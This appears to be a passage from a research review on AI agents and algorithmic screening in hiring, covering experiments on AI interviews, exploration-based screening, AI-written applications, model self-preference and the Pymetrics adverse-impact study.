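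*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a simulated freelance platform on which AI workers bid for jobs, train and earn reputations. Eight language models competed against two simple strategies for 100 rounds. The two most successful models each won about 15% of the market, so neither dominated.

Market rules strongly affected the results. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning bids, agents undercut one another, prices kept falling and agents trained less. Jobseekers' agents could undercut one another on wages in the same way if a platform showed them what others had accepted. Concentration also rose when one agent could do many jobs at once. A recruiting agent can copy itself to do this but a human worker cannot, so this result may apply more to competition between hiring vendors than between jobseekers. In a separate test with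 agents that acted at random, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have equal shares and close to 1 when one agent has nearly everything, was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types.

The simulation closest to AI agents choosing job candidates comes from freight. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (July 2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had 50 AI buyers choose among 20 haulage companies every day for 30 simulated days. The buyers ran on small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each saw a list of the companies' prices, customer ratings and capacity, and ranked its top three. If the first choice was full, the load went to the second, then the third.

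The buyers converged on the same few companies on the first day, before they had any experience of the market and without seeing one another's choices. With one set of haulage companies, up to 38 of the 50 buyers chose the same company, which was the favourite of all three suppliers' models. On average, the top three companies received 79% of first choices that day.

The market then partly corrected itself. The favourite could not carry everything, so some loads went to other companies, including newcomers with no ratings. Busy companies also raised their prices. The top three's share fell to 42%, still more than twice the 18% that random choice would produce. The correction also raised average prices from 0.53 to 0.96 units.

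The platform's choices had large effects, which supports the idea that controlling the interface gives a platform power. With OpenAI's model, concentration stayed low when each buyer saw up to ten companies but rose steeply when each saw 15. It did not rise with Anthropic's model. Longer lists overlap more, so more buyers see the favourite. Showing how much capacity each company had left cut the top three companies' final share from 46% to 29% and doubled the buyers' gains. Mixing the three suppliers' models had no clear effect, although five runs were too few to rule out a modest one.

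The study makes it plausible that employers' agents could favour the same candidates without the employers agreeing to it, even if the agents came from different suppliers. It cannot show how often this would happen. All 50 buyers had the same prompt apart from a stated priority, whereas real employers write different job descriptions and look for different things. Ezaki and colleagues regard the first-day result as an upper bound.

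The correction may also work differently in a labour market. A haulage company can serve many customers a day, but a worker usually takes one job, so no worker can take most of the jobs. Once the favourite candidate accepts an offer, the other employers move down their lists. People at the bottom of every list face the greater danger, because employers stop hiring when they have filled their vacancies. Newcomers in the simulation recovered because they got overflow work and every buyer could see the resulting ratings. Rejected applicants get no such trial, and employers do not publish ratings of the people they hire.

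Haulage companies in the simulation also accepted any load they had room for, while candidates can refuse an offer. The companies' reliability did not affect whether loads arrived, so buyers lost nothing by choosing badly. Employers do lose from bad hires and may correct an agent that makes them. They may even have a reason to want agents that differ from their rivals'. In a worked example in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), 73% of two firms' hires are highly productive if their agents use different information about applicants, and 69% if they use the same.

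A more direct test would be to send one set of applications to several employers' agents, each with its own job description and instructions, and count how many shortlists each applicant reached.

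## Controlled experiments: what adopters and applicants gain or lose from AI in hiring

An early lead in using AI agents for hiring is worth defending only if the agents improve hiring. Vendors' figures cannot show whether they do, because employers that buy an agent differ from those that do not. A controlled experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing which applicants deal with the AI.

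### AI interviews for call-centre jobs

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report an experiment on people who applied for customer service jobs in the Philippines through PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment outsourcer owned by the call-centre group Teleperformance. The employers were large American and European companies with 43 client accounts in total. PSG received 70,884 applications from 7 March to 7 June 2025 and found 67,056 eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. In the other 13,396 cases, the applicant could choose.

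The agent told applicants that it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics such as commuting, shift work and career goals. It could also ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of English and reasoning. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to make an offer, so the experiment tests the use of AI to gather information about applicants but not to reject them.

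| Share of applications that led to | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| a start in the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| at least a month in the job | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

AI interviews produced about ten more new starters per 1,000 applications, but those starters were no more likely to stay for a month. In both groups, 82% were still there, so the whole gain came from more offers and more people turning up to start work. A month is a short test of retention in an industry where, by some estimates, up to 60% of staff leave each year.

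The likelier of two explanations is that the AI gathered better information. It covered at least ten topics in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. The other explanation is that recruiters judged the AI's interviews more generously than their own. They scored the AI's interviews slightly higher (an average of 2.01 out of 3, against 1.90), although the AI group did slightly worse on the English test and about the same on reasoning. But lower standards should have led more of the people they accepted to drop out, and fewer did. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

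The agent broke down in 7% of interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue with an AI. Still, 78% of applicants who could choose picked the AI, perhaps because it was available at any hour. Those who chose it had lower average test scores than those who chose a person.

The researchers registered their design in advance, and PSG had no part in the analysis. After the experiment, Jabarian took an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist.

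### What the first user can keep

The early adopter here was PSG, an intermediary. Its clients, the employers, received more staff from the same number of applicants without buying or running an agent.

Separating private gains from copyable ones helps in judging whether PSG could defend its lead. A private gain depends on something only the first user has, such as its own records, while a copyable gain comes from something on sale, so a rival could have it a month later.

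Other firms could probably copy most of PSG's gain, because an outside vendor supplied the technology. Jabarian and Henkel could not name the vendor, so they estimated costs from the public prices of a comparable one, which started at eight cents a minute. They estimated that an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, compared with $2.48 for a human interview at Philippine wages. With a set-up cost of $10,000, the AI would pay for itself after 8,475 interviews at the lowest price and never at the highest. In a high-wage country, where they put the cost of a human interview at $6.37, it would pay for itself after 1,972 interviews at the lowest price. These estimates are deliberately cautious and do not come from PSG's accounts.

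The figures suggest that an employer's size matters more than how early it adopts. An employer that interviews 200 people a year would need 42 years to recover the set-up cost at Philippine wages and about ten in a high-wage country. A vendor could remove this obstacle by charging a subscription instead.

Experience could still give the first user a private gain. In Jabarian and Henkel's cost model, breakdowns become rarer because the vendor improves its software, which helps all its customers, and because PSG improves its own interview scripts as it holds more interviews, which helps only PSG. The model assumes that the breakdown rate falls from 25% at launch to 5% after a year, and that each breakdown costs as much as a human interview. At Philippine wages, the improvement is worth about 50 cents per interview (20% of the $2.48 cost of a human interview). A rival that started a year later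 would therefore be at most 50 cents per interview worse off at first, and only if none of the improvement came from the vendor. Jabarian and Henkel do not estimate each source's share. They also chose the 25% to be pessimistic, so the real disadvantage is probably smaller.

PSG's records of which interviewees took the job and stayed could be worth more than its scripts, because a rival cannot buy them. How a company organises its recruiters' work is also hard to copy. Among online applicants who got a job, the AI held interviews sooner than recruiters did, but recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to decide, compared with 2.6 days after their own interviews. The whole process took 22 days with the AI and 19 without it. A firm that removed the delay in decisions would have an advantage that the software alone does not provide.

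Some of the gain could also disappear once rivals adopt the same agent. Applicants for these jobs often apply to several recruitment firms at once, so some of PSG's extra starters might otherwise have found work through a competitor. The experiment compares applicants within PSG, so it cannot measure how many would have.

### AI interviews as an extra step

PSG's agent replaced an interview that applicants would have had anyway. An employer can also use AI to interview people at a stage when a recruiter would only have read their résumés. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of *Better Together*, reports two experiments that tested this on the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the authors work. Candidates answered an AI's questions for 30 to 40 minutes, and the AI wrote a report rating their skills.

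The first experiment covered 1,108 candidates for four technical jobs, all of whom had completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly divided them between recruiters who saw the AI's report and recruiters who saw only the résumé and a keyword-based score. Hiring managers then interviewed the people on each group's shortlist without knowing which list they came from. They passed 46% of those shortlisted with the report and 29% of those shortlisted without it. The two shortlists had only 140 people in total, so the true difference could be from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

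In the second experiment, 34,493 people applied for one junior engineering job. The researchers invited 25,536 of them, chosen at random, to an AI interview before a recruiter considered them. Each group produced a shortlist of 35. Hiring managers passed 54% of the AI group's shortlist and 34% of the other group's, but with shortlists this small, a gap of this size could arise by chance about 15% of the time.

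Three-quarters of the people invited to the AI interview in the second experiment did not complete it, and in practice recruiters ignored them. The roughly 6,400 who completed it spent a total of 3,200 to 4,300 hours competing for 35 places on a shortlist. The employer's better shortlist therefore came partly from applicants' unpaid work.

The dropouts' résumés scored only slightly lower than those of people who finished the interview. Five months later, 16% of the dropouts listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who finished the interview but failed it. This suggests that a long AI interview favours people searching hardest for work. Aka and colleagues also cite an experiment by Avery and co-authors with about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs. Requiring an AI-evaluated interview cut the number who continued by about 53% and deterred women and the best-qualified applicants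 most.

The report was most useful when résumés were least informative. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who finished the interview had listed a required skill that the AI rated as "Not Familiar", the lowest grade. An independent developer who checked 60 of the interviews agreed with the AI on 96% of its skill ratings. In older data from the platform, adding the report improved predictions of who would pass the final interview much more for junior candidates than for others.

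Any employer can buy such interviews, but the gain may shrink as more employers do. If every employer required one, someone applying for ten jobs a week would spend about six hours on AI interviews and would probably start refusing some. Early adopters face less competition for applicants' time. This is a guess, since neither experiment tested what happens when many employers use them at once.

### An algorithm that takes chances

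An employer is more likely to keep a gain to itself when it learns something by hiring that its rivals have not learned. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) shows how a screening algorithm could be designed to gain such knowledge. It treats hiring as a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler can keep playing the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) or try others to find out what they pay (exploration). An ordinary screening model trained on past hires only exploits.

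The researchers tested their algorithm on nearly 90,000 applications that one Fortune 500 company received over 40 months. According to MIT Sloan, the company rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés, and 10% of those who passed accepted a job offer. That makes roughly 4,500 people who passed and 450 hires. The company's records can't show how the other 85,000 would have done, so a model trained on them couldn't learn this.

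The researchers compared three algorithms. One learned from past applications and never changed. Another updated itself after each round of 100 applicants. The third also updated itself, but added an exploration bonus to applicants' scores when its prediction of how they would do was uncertain. HR Dive reports that the bonus took account of factors such as an unusual degree subject, location or work history.

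A simplified, invented example shows how the bonus works. An employer has interviewed 400 economics graduates and hired 48 of them (12%). It has interviewed 11 music graduates and hired one (9%). An ordinary model ranks the economists higher, but 11 interviews are weak evidence about music graduates in general. The usual margin for chance, one standard error, is about 9 percentage points for the music graduates and less than 2 for the economists. If the algorithm adds this margin to each rate, the music graduates score about 18% and the economists about 14%, so it interviews more music graduates. If the employer has hired only six of them after 100 interviews, their score falls to about 8% and the algorithm returns to the economists. If it has hired 15, their score is about 19%, and the employer has found good candidates whom the ordinary model would have kept rejecting.

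Li and colleagues found that the exploring algorithm chose people who were more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters chose, and that its choices were more diverse. The algorithms without the exploration bonus also improved hiring rates, but they selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

The researchers ran this test on past applications, not in a live trial, so they had to estimate how people the company never interviewed would have done. They also measured quality by whether the company hired the person, not by how well the person did the job.

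A rival can copy the formula, which the researchers published, but not the interview results. In the example, a competitor would have to hold its own 89 extra interviews to learn whether music graduates are worth considering. An employer with 90,000 applications can do that, but a firm that hires three people a year never gathers enough results to learn from. Of the approaches in these experiments, exploration is therefore the most likely to give a lasting lead, though mainly to large employers.

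### Applicants who write with AI

Applicants can gain from AI too. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labour market. Some of them got help from an algorithm that improved their writing but did not generate text. Their résumés had fewer errors, and employers hired them 8% more often, at 10% higher wages, and were no less satisfied with them. Clearer writing seems to have helped employers see what applicants could do.

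Software that writes the whole application has a different effect. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where workers bid for short jobs. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that wrote a cover letter for a job in one click. The researchers compared members with and without the tool, before and after its launch, using 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs.

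Letters by workers with access to the tool matched the job advertisements more closely, and their chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) rose by 5.2%, though the callback result did not hold up in all the researchers' checks. The effect on the whole market was clearer. Before the launch, a closely tailored letter was a good sign that the worker would get a callback. Afterwards that correlation fell by 52%, mostly within a month. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell which were which. Workers who had always tailored their own letters therefore lost an advantage when others began using the tool.

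Employers relied more on the reputation score that Freelancer.com calculates from past work, and its correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. This favours established workers over newcomers and gives the platform's score more influence over who gets work. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages. Their comparison was not randomised, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month before the tool launched, so the estimates of what workers gained depend on the assumption that GPT-4's effect had already settled.

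Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the same platform and simulated a market in which tailored letters take no effort to write. In the simulation, employers hire the most able workers 19% less often. They did not observe this in practice, but it fits the fall in the value of tailored letters.

Applicants' gains from writing with AI are very easy to copy because anyone can buy the same tool. On Freelancer.com, a tailored letter lost much of its value within weeks.

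### Models that prefer their own writing

If AI models favour text they wrote themselves, knowing which model an employer uses would be an advantage that fewer applicants share. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models do this, using 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. They deleted the short summary at the top of each résumé and had a language model write a new one from the rest. Then they showed the same model only the two summaries and asked which was stronger.

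After the researchers controlled for writing quality, the larger models chose their own summary 67 to 82 percentage points more often than the human one. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the largest gap, picking its own version about 91 times in 100. The models tested against human judges preferred their own version even when the judges thought the human one was better.

Preferences between models were weaker and less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of GPT-4o and LLaMA, but by only 12 to 16 points, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. An applicant who used any of these models would therefore have had most of the advantage over someone who used none, even without knowing which model the employer used.

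Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. The model chose four résumés from ten, five with human-written summaries and five with summaries it had written itself. Résumés with its own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The set-up exaggerates what would happen in practice, because the two sets of résumés described the same five people and differed only in their summaries, whereas real applicants also differ in experience.

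Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, used newer models and found much smaller effects. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letters, it mattered a fair amount which model had written them. When they also saw the CV, as an employer normally would, applications with letters by the most favoured model gained only 0.12 points on average. By comparison, strong and moderate candidates differed by 2.25 points on their CVs alone.

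Their figures can also be used to estimate how much an applicant would gain from knowing which model the employer uses. When evaluators saw the CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the strongest preference for its own letters, scoring them 0.22 points above its average for the same candidates. The nine evaluators together scored those letters 0.10 points above their average. An applicant using DeepSeek V4 Flash would therefore gain about 0.12 points from knowing that the employer used it too. The gain would be 0.07 points for GPT-5-mini and 0.02 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own letters.

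A small difference can still matter near the cut-off. In the worst combination, where the stronger candidates used a small model that runs on a laptop and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, about two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because of the letters. But random variation in the scores displaced about two in 25 even when everyone used the same model. Pagan and colleagues conclude that the bias mostly harms people who cannot pay for better models. This may be too strong, since the big companies' chatbots have free versions, but the small laptop models did worst with every evaluator.

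The preferences seem to come mostly from ordinary features of the writing, above all how closely a letter matches the job advertisement and, when the evaluator can see it, the CV. An applicant can improve these features with any good model. Presentation also swayed AI screeners in other tests. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, rewrote résumés without changing the evidence of competence and found that the decisions of six openly available models were unstable. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that many models picked the better-qualified of two candidates less than 95% of the time and struggled to treat equally qualified candidates alike. These weaknesses also reduce what an employer gains from adopting such a screener early.

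Employers can reduce the bias with simple changes. Xu and colleagues instructed the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, which cut GPT-4o's preference for its own text from 82 points to 61 and LLaMA's from 79 to 30. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut both figures to 30 or less. An applicant's inside knowledge could therefore become useless if an employer changed its instructions or model.

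Few applicants would know which model an employer uses, because employers seldom say. A coaching service that handled thousands of applications might work it out from which ones succeeded. A company that supplied both the writing tool and the screening model would know from the start, and OpenAI could be in that position if it opens its jobs platform.

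## One platform, several employers' models: what the vendor learns

An employer that experiments with unusual applicants gains knowledge that its rivals cannot buy. A vendor with hundreds of clients seems to have a much larger advantage because it can learn from all of their hires at once, which is the premise of the data-advantage model. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains that pooling data improves predictions if firms are solving essentially the same prediction problem.

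Few researchers have had the data to check whether employers are in that position when they hire. Liu and Ge (2025) say in *Employee Turnover Prediction* that few studies have predicted individual resignations across several firms.

### Three employers and one questionnaire

*Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) provides the most direct test. It studied three of the largest clients of a hiring platform in Mexico. Firm A is a consumer goods company that hires warehouse and delivery staff, Firm B is a chain of coffee shops, and Firm C sells clothing and similar goods. All three use the same 42-question assessment, which people answer through a WhatsApp chatbot. Six questions cover each of seven traits, including emotional control, rule adherence and collaboration.

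Before a client starts screening with the platform, it hires as usual for a while, gives the new staff the assessment, and records who is still there after 90 days. This gave the researchers 8,119 records with known outcomes. At Firm A 36% of these workers stayed beyond 90 days, compared with 66% at Firm B and 41% at Firm C.

The researchers then trained a separate model on each firm's records. They did not have access to the platform's own models, so they built theirs from the same answers. They used random forests, which average the predictions of hundreds of decision trees and can detect complicated patterns, such as a trait that matters only in combination with another.

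Each model was tested on pairs of workers whose records were not used to train it, one who stayed and one who left. The measure was how often the model gave the stayer the higher score, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Each model was also tested on the other two firms' workers.

| Model trained at | Tested at Firm A | Tested at Firm B | Tested at Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 85.5% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
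| Firm B | 48.5% | 89.1% | 47.3% |
| Firm C | 49.4% | 51.4% | 91.4% |

Each model was right at least 85% of the time at its own firm and did no better than chance at the others. Knowing who stays in a warehouse job did not help predict who stays at a coffee shop. If a vendor's clients all differed this much, adding more of them would do little to improve its predictions for the next one.

This experiment tests whether a model works at other firms, which is slightly different from testing whether pooled data help. The researchers did not compare the separate forests with one trained on all three firms' records. Such a forest may not have found much, though. In simple regressions on the combined records, the firm a worker had joined explained about 20 times as much about retention as the seven traits did.

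More data from the same employer did help. Models trained on half of a firm's records ranked 79% to 85% of pairs correctly, seven to nine points below the figures in the table. The platform's records on a client therefore give that client a reason to stay but do little to win new clients.

The accuracy within each firm is surprisingly high for a personality questionnaire. Logistic regression, a simpler method, ranked only 53% to 58% of pairs correctly using the same answers. The researchers split the training and test data by application rather than by person, so if some workers had two records, a forest could have matched one to the other. In that case the assessment would predict retention at any firm less well than the table suggests.

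### Where hiring data do travel

*Biographical Data in Employment Selection* (Rothstein, Erwin and colleagues, 1990) found that one set of questions could predict supervisors' performance ratings across many employers. The study began with 128 questions about people's backgrounds and work habits, tested them on more than 10,000 supervisors in 39 organisations, and kept only the 41 that predicted performance in all five groups of employers. Among about 11,000 other supervisors in 79 organisations, the resulting score had a correlation of 0.32 with performance ratings. At that correlation, if two supervisors are picked at random, the one with the higher score has the better rating about 60% of the time.

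A vendor may not need to pool data from several employers. *Generalizable Biographical Data Validity Can Be Achieved Without Multi-Organizational Development and Keying* (Carlson, Scullen and colleagues, 1999) describes a questionnaire whose scoring came from one company, Standard Oil of New Jersey. Scores on it had a correlation of 0.53 with how quickly 7,334 managers in 24 other organisations had risen. If one employer's records can produce a test that works elsewhere, a new vendor with one good client could compete with a vendor that has hundreds. Both studies share an author who worked for the consultancy behind the questionnaires, so he had an interest in showing that they worked everywhere.

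These findings are compatible with the Mexican ones. Rothstein and colleagues discarded anything that predicted well in only some organisations, and supervisors' duties were very similar across their organisations. A random forest trained at one firm can use any pattern that improves its predictions there, including patterns that exist nowhere else. The older questionnaires also predicted ratings and promotion, which may depend less than resignations do on an employer's pay, shifts and location. Nobody has yet applied the 1990 method to the Mexican data by keeping only the patterns that hold at all three firms.

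Pooling should work best when clients hire for the same job. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studies a vendor whose test rates applicants green, yellow or red for one kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The data cover 15 client firms. Workers hired after a location introduced the test stayed substantially longer than those hired without it. Among workers who had left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds, in jobs where the median stay was 99 days. The study measures the value of the test, but not how much the vendor gained from having 15 clients instead of one.

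LinkedIn's candidate search is a clearer case of pooling, though an old one. *Entity Personalized Talent Search Models with Tree Interaction Features* (Ozcaglar, Geyik and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that adds three scores. The first comes from a model trained on all recruiters' activity, the second from the individual recruiter's history and the third from the history of the recruiter's contract. A new recruiter has no history, so the score depends on the shared model alone. In a three-week live test in 2018, the combined system raised the share of recruiters' messages that got a positive reply by 2% to 3%, compared with a system trained only on everyone's data.

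A new vendor would have no shared model of this kind. But LinkedIn trained its system on the latest 45 days of activity and updated it daily, so its advantage came from having many recruiters at the time, not from starting early. The system also predicted whether a recruiter would write to someone and get a positive reply, which probably varies less between employers than whether a new hire will stay.

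Vendors say their records give them an edge over general AI models. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, who all work for the hiring-software company Eightfold, compared its scoring model with nine general language models on about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs. Eightfold's model ranked a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best general models.

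The comparison favours Eightfold, because the general models were given no examples of past decisions, and newer models have since replaced them. A candidate counted as a success if the employer interviewed them, made them an offer or hired them. As with LinkedIn's "top match" ratings, the score may have influenced the decisions it was meant to predict. The test also cannot show whether Eightfold needed many clients to learn what it did or could have learned it from a few. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a later audit of language models as résumé screeners, found that changing the order of the résumés changed the models' choices. It advises employers to calibrate such tools on their own job profiles, which requires local data.

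### Scoring every applicant for every employer

Even when one firm's data don't improve another firm's predictions, a platform can learn something by comparing their models. Every applicant in Mexico answers the same 42 questions, so the platform can run any client's model on any applicant. Alidaee and colleagues did this with 172,242 applications that the three firms received after they began screening. Alone, each firm could have scored only its own applicants with its own model.

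In an invented example, Ana, Bruno and Carla have all applied to a warehouse. The platform also serves a café, and it calculates each applicant's chance of staying 90 days at each business.

| Applicant | Warehouse | Café | Warehouse, recalibrated | Café, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25% | 75% | 40% | 60% |
| Bruno | 33% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Carla | 43% | 57% | 60% | 40% |
| Average | 34% | 66% | 50% | 50% |

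The first two columns suggest that all three should go to the café, where Ana's chance is 50 points higher, Bruno's 33 and Carla's 14. But this is partly because the café keeps nearly everyone longer, perhaps because its hours or pay are better. Recalibration removes that general difference by turning each chance into odds and multiplying all of an employer's odds by the same number, chosen so that every employer has the same average. Here the warehouse's odds double, so Ana's go from 1:3 to 2:3, a 40% chance. The café's odds halve. The order of applicants at each employer stays the same.

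After recalibration, Ana still suits the café better than the warehouse, by 20 points. Bruno suits both equally, and Carla suits the warehouse better. The warehouse on its own would know only that Ana was its weakest applicant.

In the real data, the researchers measured the gap between each applicant's highest score at any of the three firms and their score at the firm they had applied to. The gap averaged 21.8 points. It was 26.9 points for the fifth of applicants with the highest average scores on the seven traits, and 16.4 for the fifth with the lowest. Recalibration reduced the average gap to 15.1 points, the top fifth's to 19.9 and the bottom fifth's to 14.2. So roughly 30% of the original gap came from some firms keeping staff longer in general, and the rest from differences in which applicants each model favoured.

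The firms' models used many of the same traits in different ways. Collaboration had the most influence on predictions on average. The models differed most clearly on emotional control. Among applicants with middling scores, a higher score was associated with a change in retention 8 to 10 points less favourable at Firm B than at Firm C.

None of these gains was observed. Nobody moved applicants between firms to test them, and the 172,242 applications have no retention records. The method also exaggerates the gains, because the best of three scores can never be lower than the score at the firm the person chose. Suppose an applicant had the same true chance of staying at every firm, and each model's prediction was typically wrong by 10 points in either direction. The highest of the three scores would still beat the chosen firm's score by about 8 points on average.

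Errors of that size are plausible. Two models trained on different halves of one firm's records produced applicant rankings with a correlation of only about 0.4. But noise cannot explain all the disagreement, since rankings from different firms' models had correlations slightly below zero.

The models also scored people unlike those they were trained on. The training data came from new hires, whereas the applicants were still trying to get a job and had more reason to give flattering answers. On workplace safety, three-quarters of applicants rated themselves above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Firm A's applicants were also about ten years older on average than those at the other two firms, and far fewer of them were women, so the coffee chain's model was trained on few people like them.

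Three employers in three industries cannot show how often hiring models fail to transfer. Two call centres in one city might have much more in common. The researchers chose clients that used the platform's standard assessment. The firms also joined at different times, so some of the differences between them may reflect changes in the labour market. Differences may also exist within a firm. J-PAL's *Combining AI and Human Judgement to Improve Labor Market Matching* describes a pilot by Alidaee and Koning with Apli, the hiring-software company that iCIMS bought. It notes that the best barista at an airport may be very different from the best one at a rural branch. The pilot gives some hiring managers better reports on applicants but does not test sending applicants elsewhere.

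### Who gets to see the comparison

Comparing employers' models is possible only if someone holds several of them and they all use the same questions, so it would be harder in a market with many small platforms. Alidaee and colleagues argue that authorities thinking of breaking up large platforms should weigh this loss. The comparison could also help governments decide how to support job seekers. Training may help most if the same people score badly with every employer, while help with job search may do more if scores depend on where people apply.

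The argument is reasonable, but it supports large platforms less strongly than it seems to, because the benefit of adding employers shrinks quickly. The study found its gaps with only three employers. If an applicant's scores vary independently between employers, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. A platform with ten suitable employers would therefore offer roughly 60% of the gain of one with 100.

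A single owner may not be necessary either. Academics made this comparison from the platform's records, and a regulator or public employment service with the same access could do it too. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026), which models the use of robots, suggests that letting data move between platforms might recover part of the gain from pooling without a monopoly. A model cannot score an applicant who has answered a different questionnaire, so hiring vendors would first have to agree on some common questions, a real obstacle that a large platform avoids.

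The bigger worry is how the platform uses knowledge that others lack. In the example, the warehouse sees a low score and rejects Ana, who never learns that the café would probably have suited her. The warehouse would lose nothing if the platform told her. But if an applicant scored 70% at the warehouse and 80% at the café, the platform would have to choose between two paying clients, and neither the applicant nor the losing client could check how it chose. The platform gains this gatekeeping power by comparing clients, even when their data don't improve one another's predictions.

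The platform can see which applicants get low scores from every client's model, a pattern that neither the applicants nor any single employer can detect. If an employer learned from the platform that an applicant had poor prospects everywhere else, it could offer that applicant lower pay. Workers would benefit from knowing which employers lose most of their staff whoever they hire, but the platform's clients have little reason to want that published.

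## One vendor, 156 employers: what shared screening does to applicants

Vendors rarely let outsiders see which applicants get low scores from all their clients. Pymetrics, whose online games compare applicants with an employer's own staff, did give Bommasani and colleagues its records from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not block publication. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, just over half of which had annual revenue above $5 billion.

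This is the first study of the decisions one vendor's software made for many employers. It is relevant to shared screening, or algorithmic monoculture, in which many employers judge applicants with the same algorithm or algorithms from the same vendor.

### From games to a recommendation

Each applicant played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. Twelve of the games were the same for every position. For each client, Pymetrics trained a model on at least 50 of the client's current staff in the role and on random people from its own database. The model therefore measured how much an applicant played like the existing staff, which may differ from how well they would do the job.

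The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored 0.5 or more. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because the average position drew 2,404 applications, more than recruiters could have read. But they do not know whom the employers interviewed or hired.

These were conventional scoring models, not agents, but the results still matter for agents because an agent can use a model like this to judge applicants.

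Pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them if the person applied to another of its clients within 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone at several employers.

### Adverse impact, job by job

Adverse impact occurs when one group's selection rate is significantly below that of the most selected group. US regulators usually test for it with the four-fifths rule, which divides the group's rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

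In an invented example, a vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 34 of 50 (68%) | 1.13 |
| Both jobs | 240 of 400 (60%) | 54 of 100 (54%) | 0.90 |

Job 1 fails the four-fifths rule. Its 20-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors, above the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. If only ten Black people had applied and four had got through, the gap would have been 1.3 standard errors, which is not significant. The problem disappears when the vendor combines the results for the two jobs.

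Something similar happened at Pymetrics. Across all positions, its models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate was 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics' researchers had earlier published similar combined figures and found no cause for concern.

US guidelines apply the test to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues did this for the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants and found adverse impact at 82 (10.6%). These positions received about 26% of applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants there at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and the equivalent shortfall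 was 29,320 applications.

The 10.6% figure is corrected for chance, because anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some large gaps by luck. Without that correction the figure is 17.6%, which may be more relevant to a regulator investigating a single employer. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the study probably undercounts the people affected.

Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it, so such checks evidently do not guarantee fair results among real applicants. But the result does little to show whether sharing a vendor makes bias worse, since 156 employers with 156 different vendors could each have had biased models. In an earlier experiment with invented résumés, large US companies discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in about 7% of positions. The methods differ too much for a close comparison with 10.6%, but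 employers can clearly discriminate without sharing a vendor.

### Rejected by every model

Systemic rejection, in which every employer a person applies to rejects them, is more closely connected with shared screening. Ten percent of people who applied to four Pymetrics positions were not recommended for any of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

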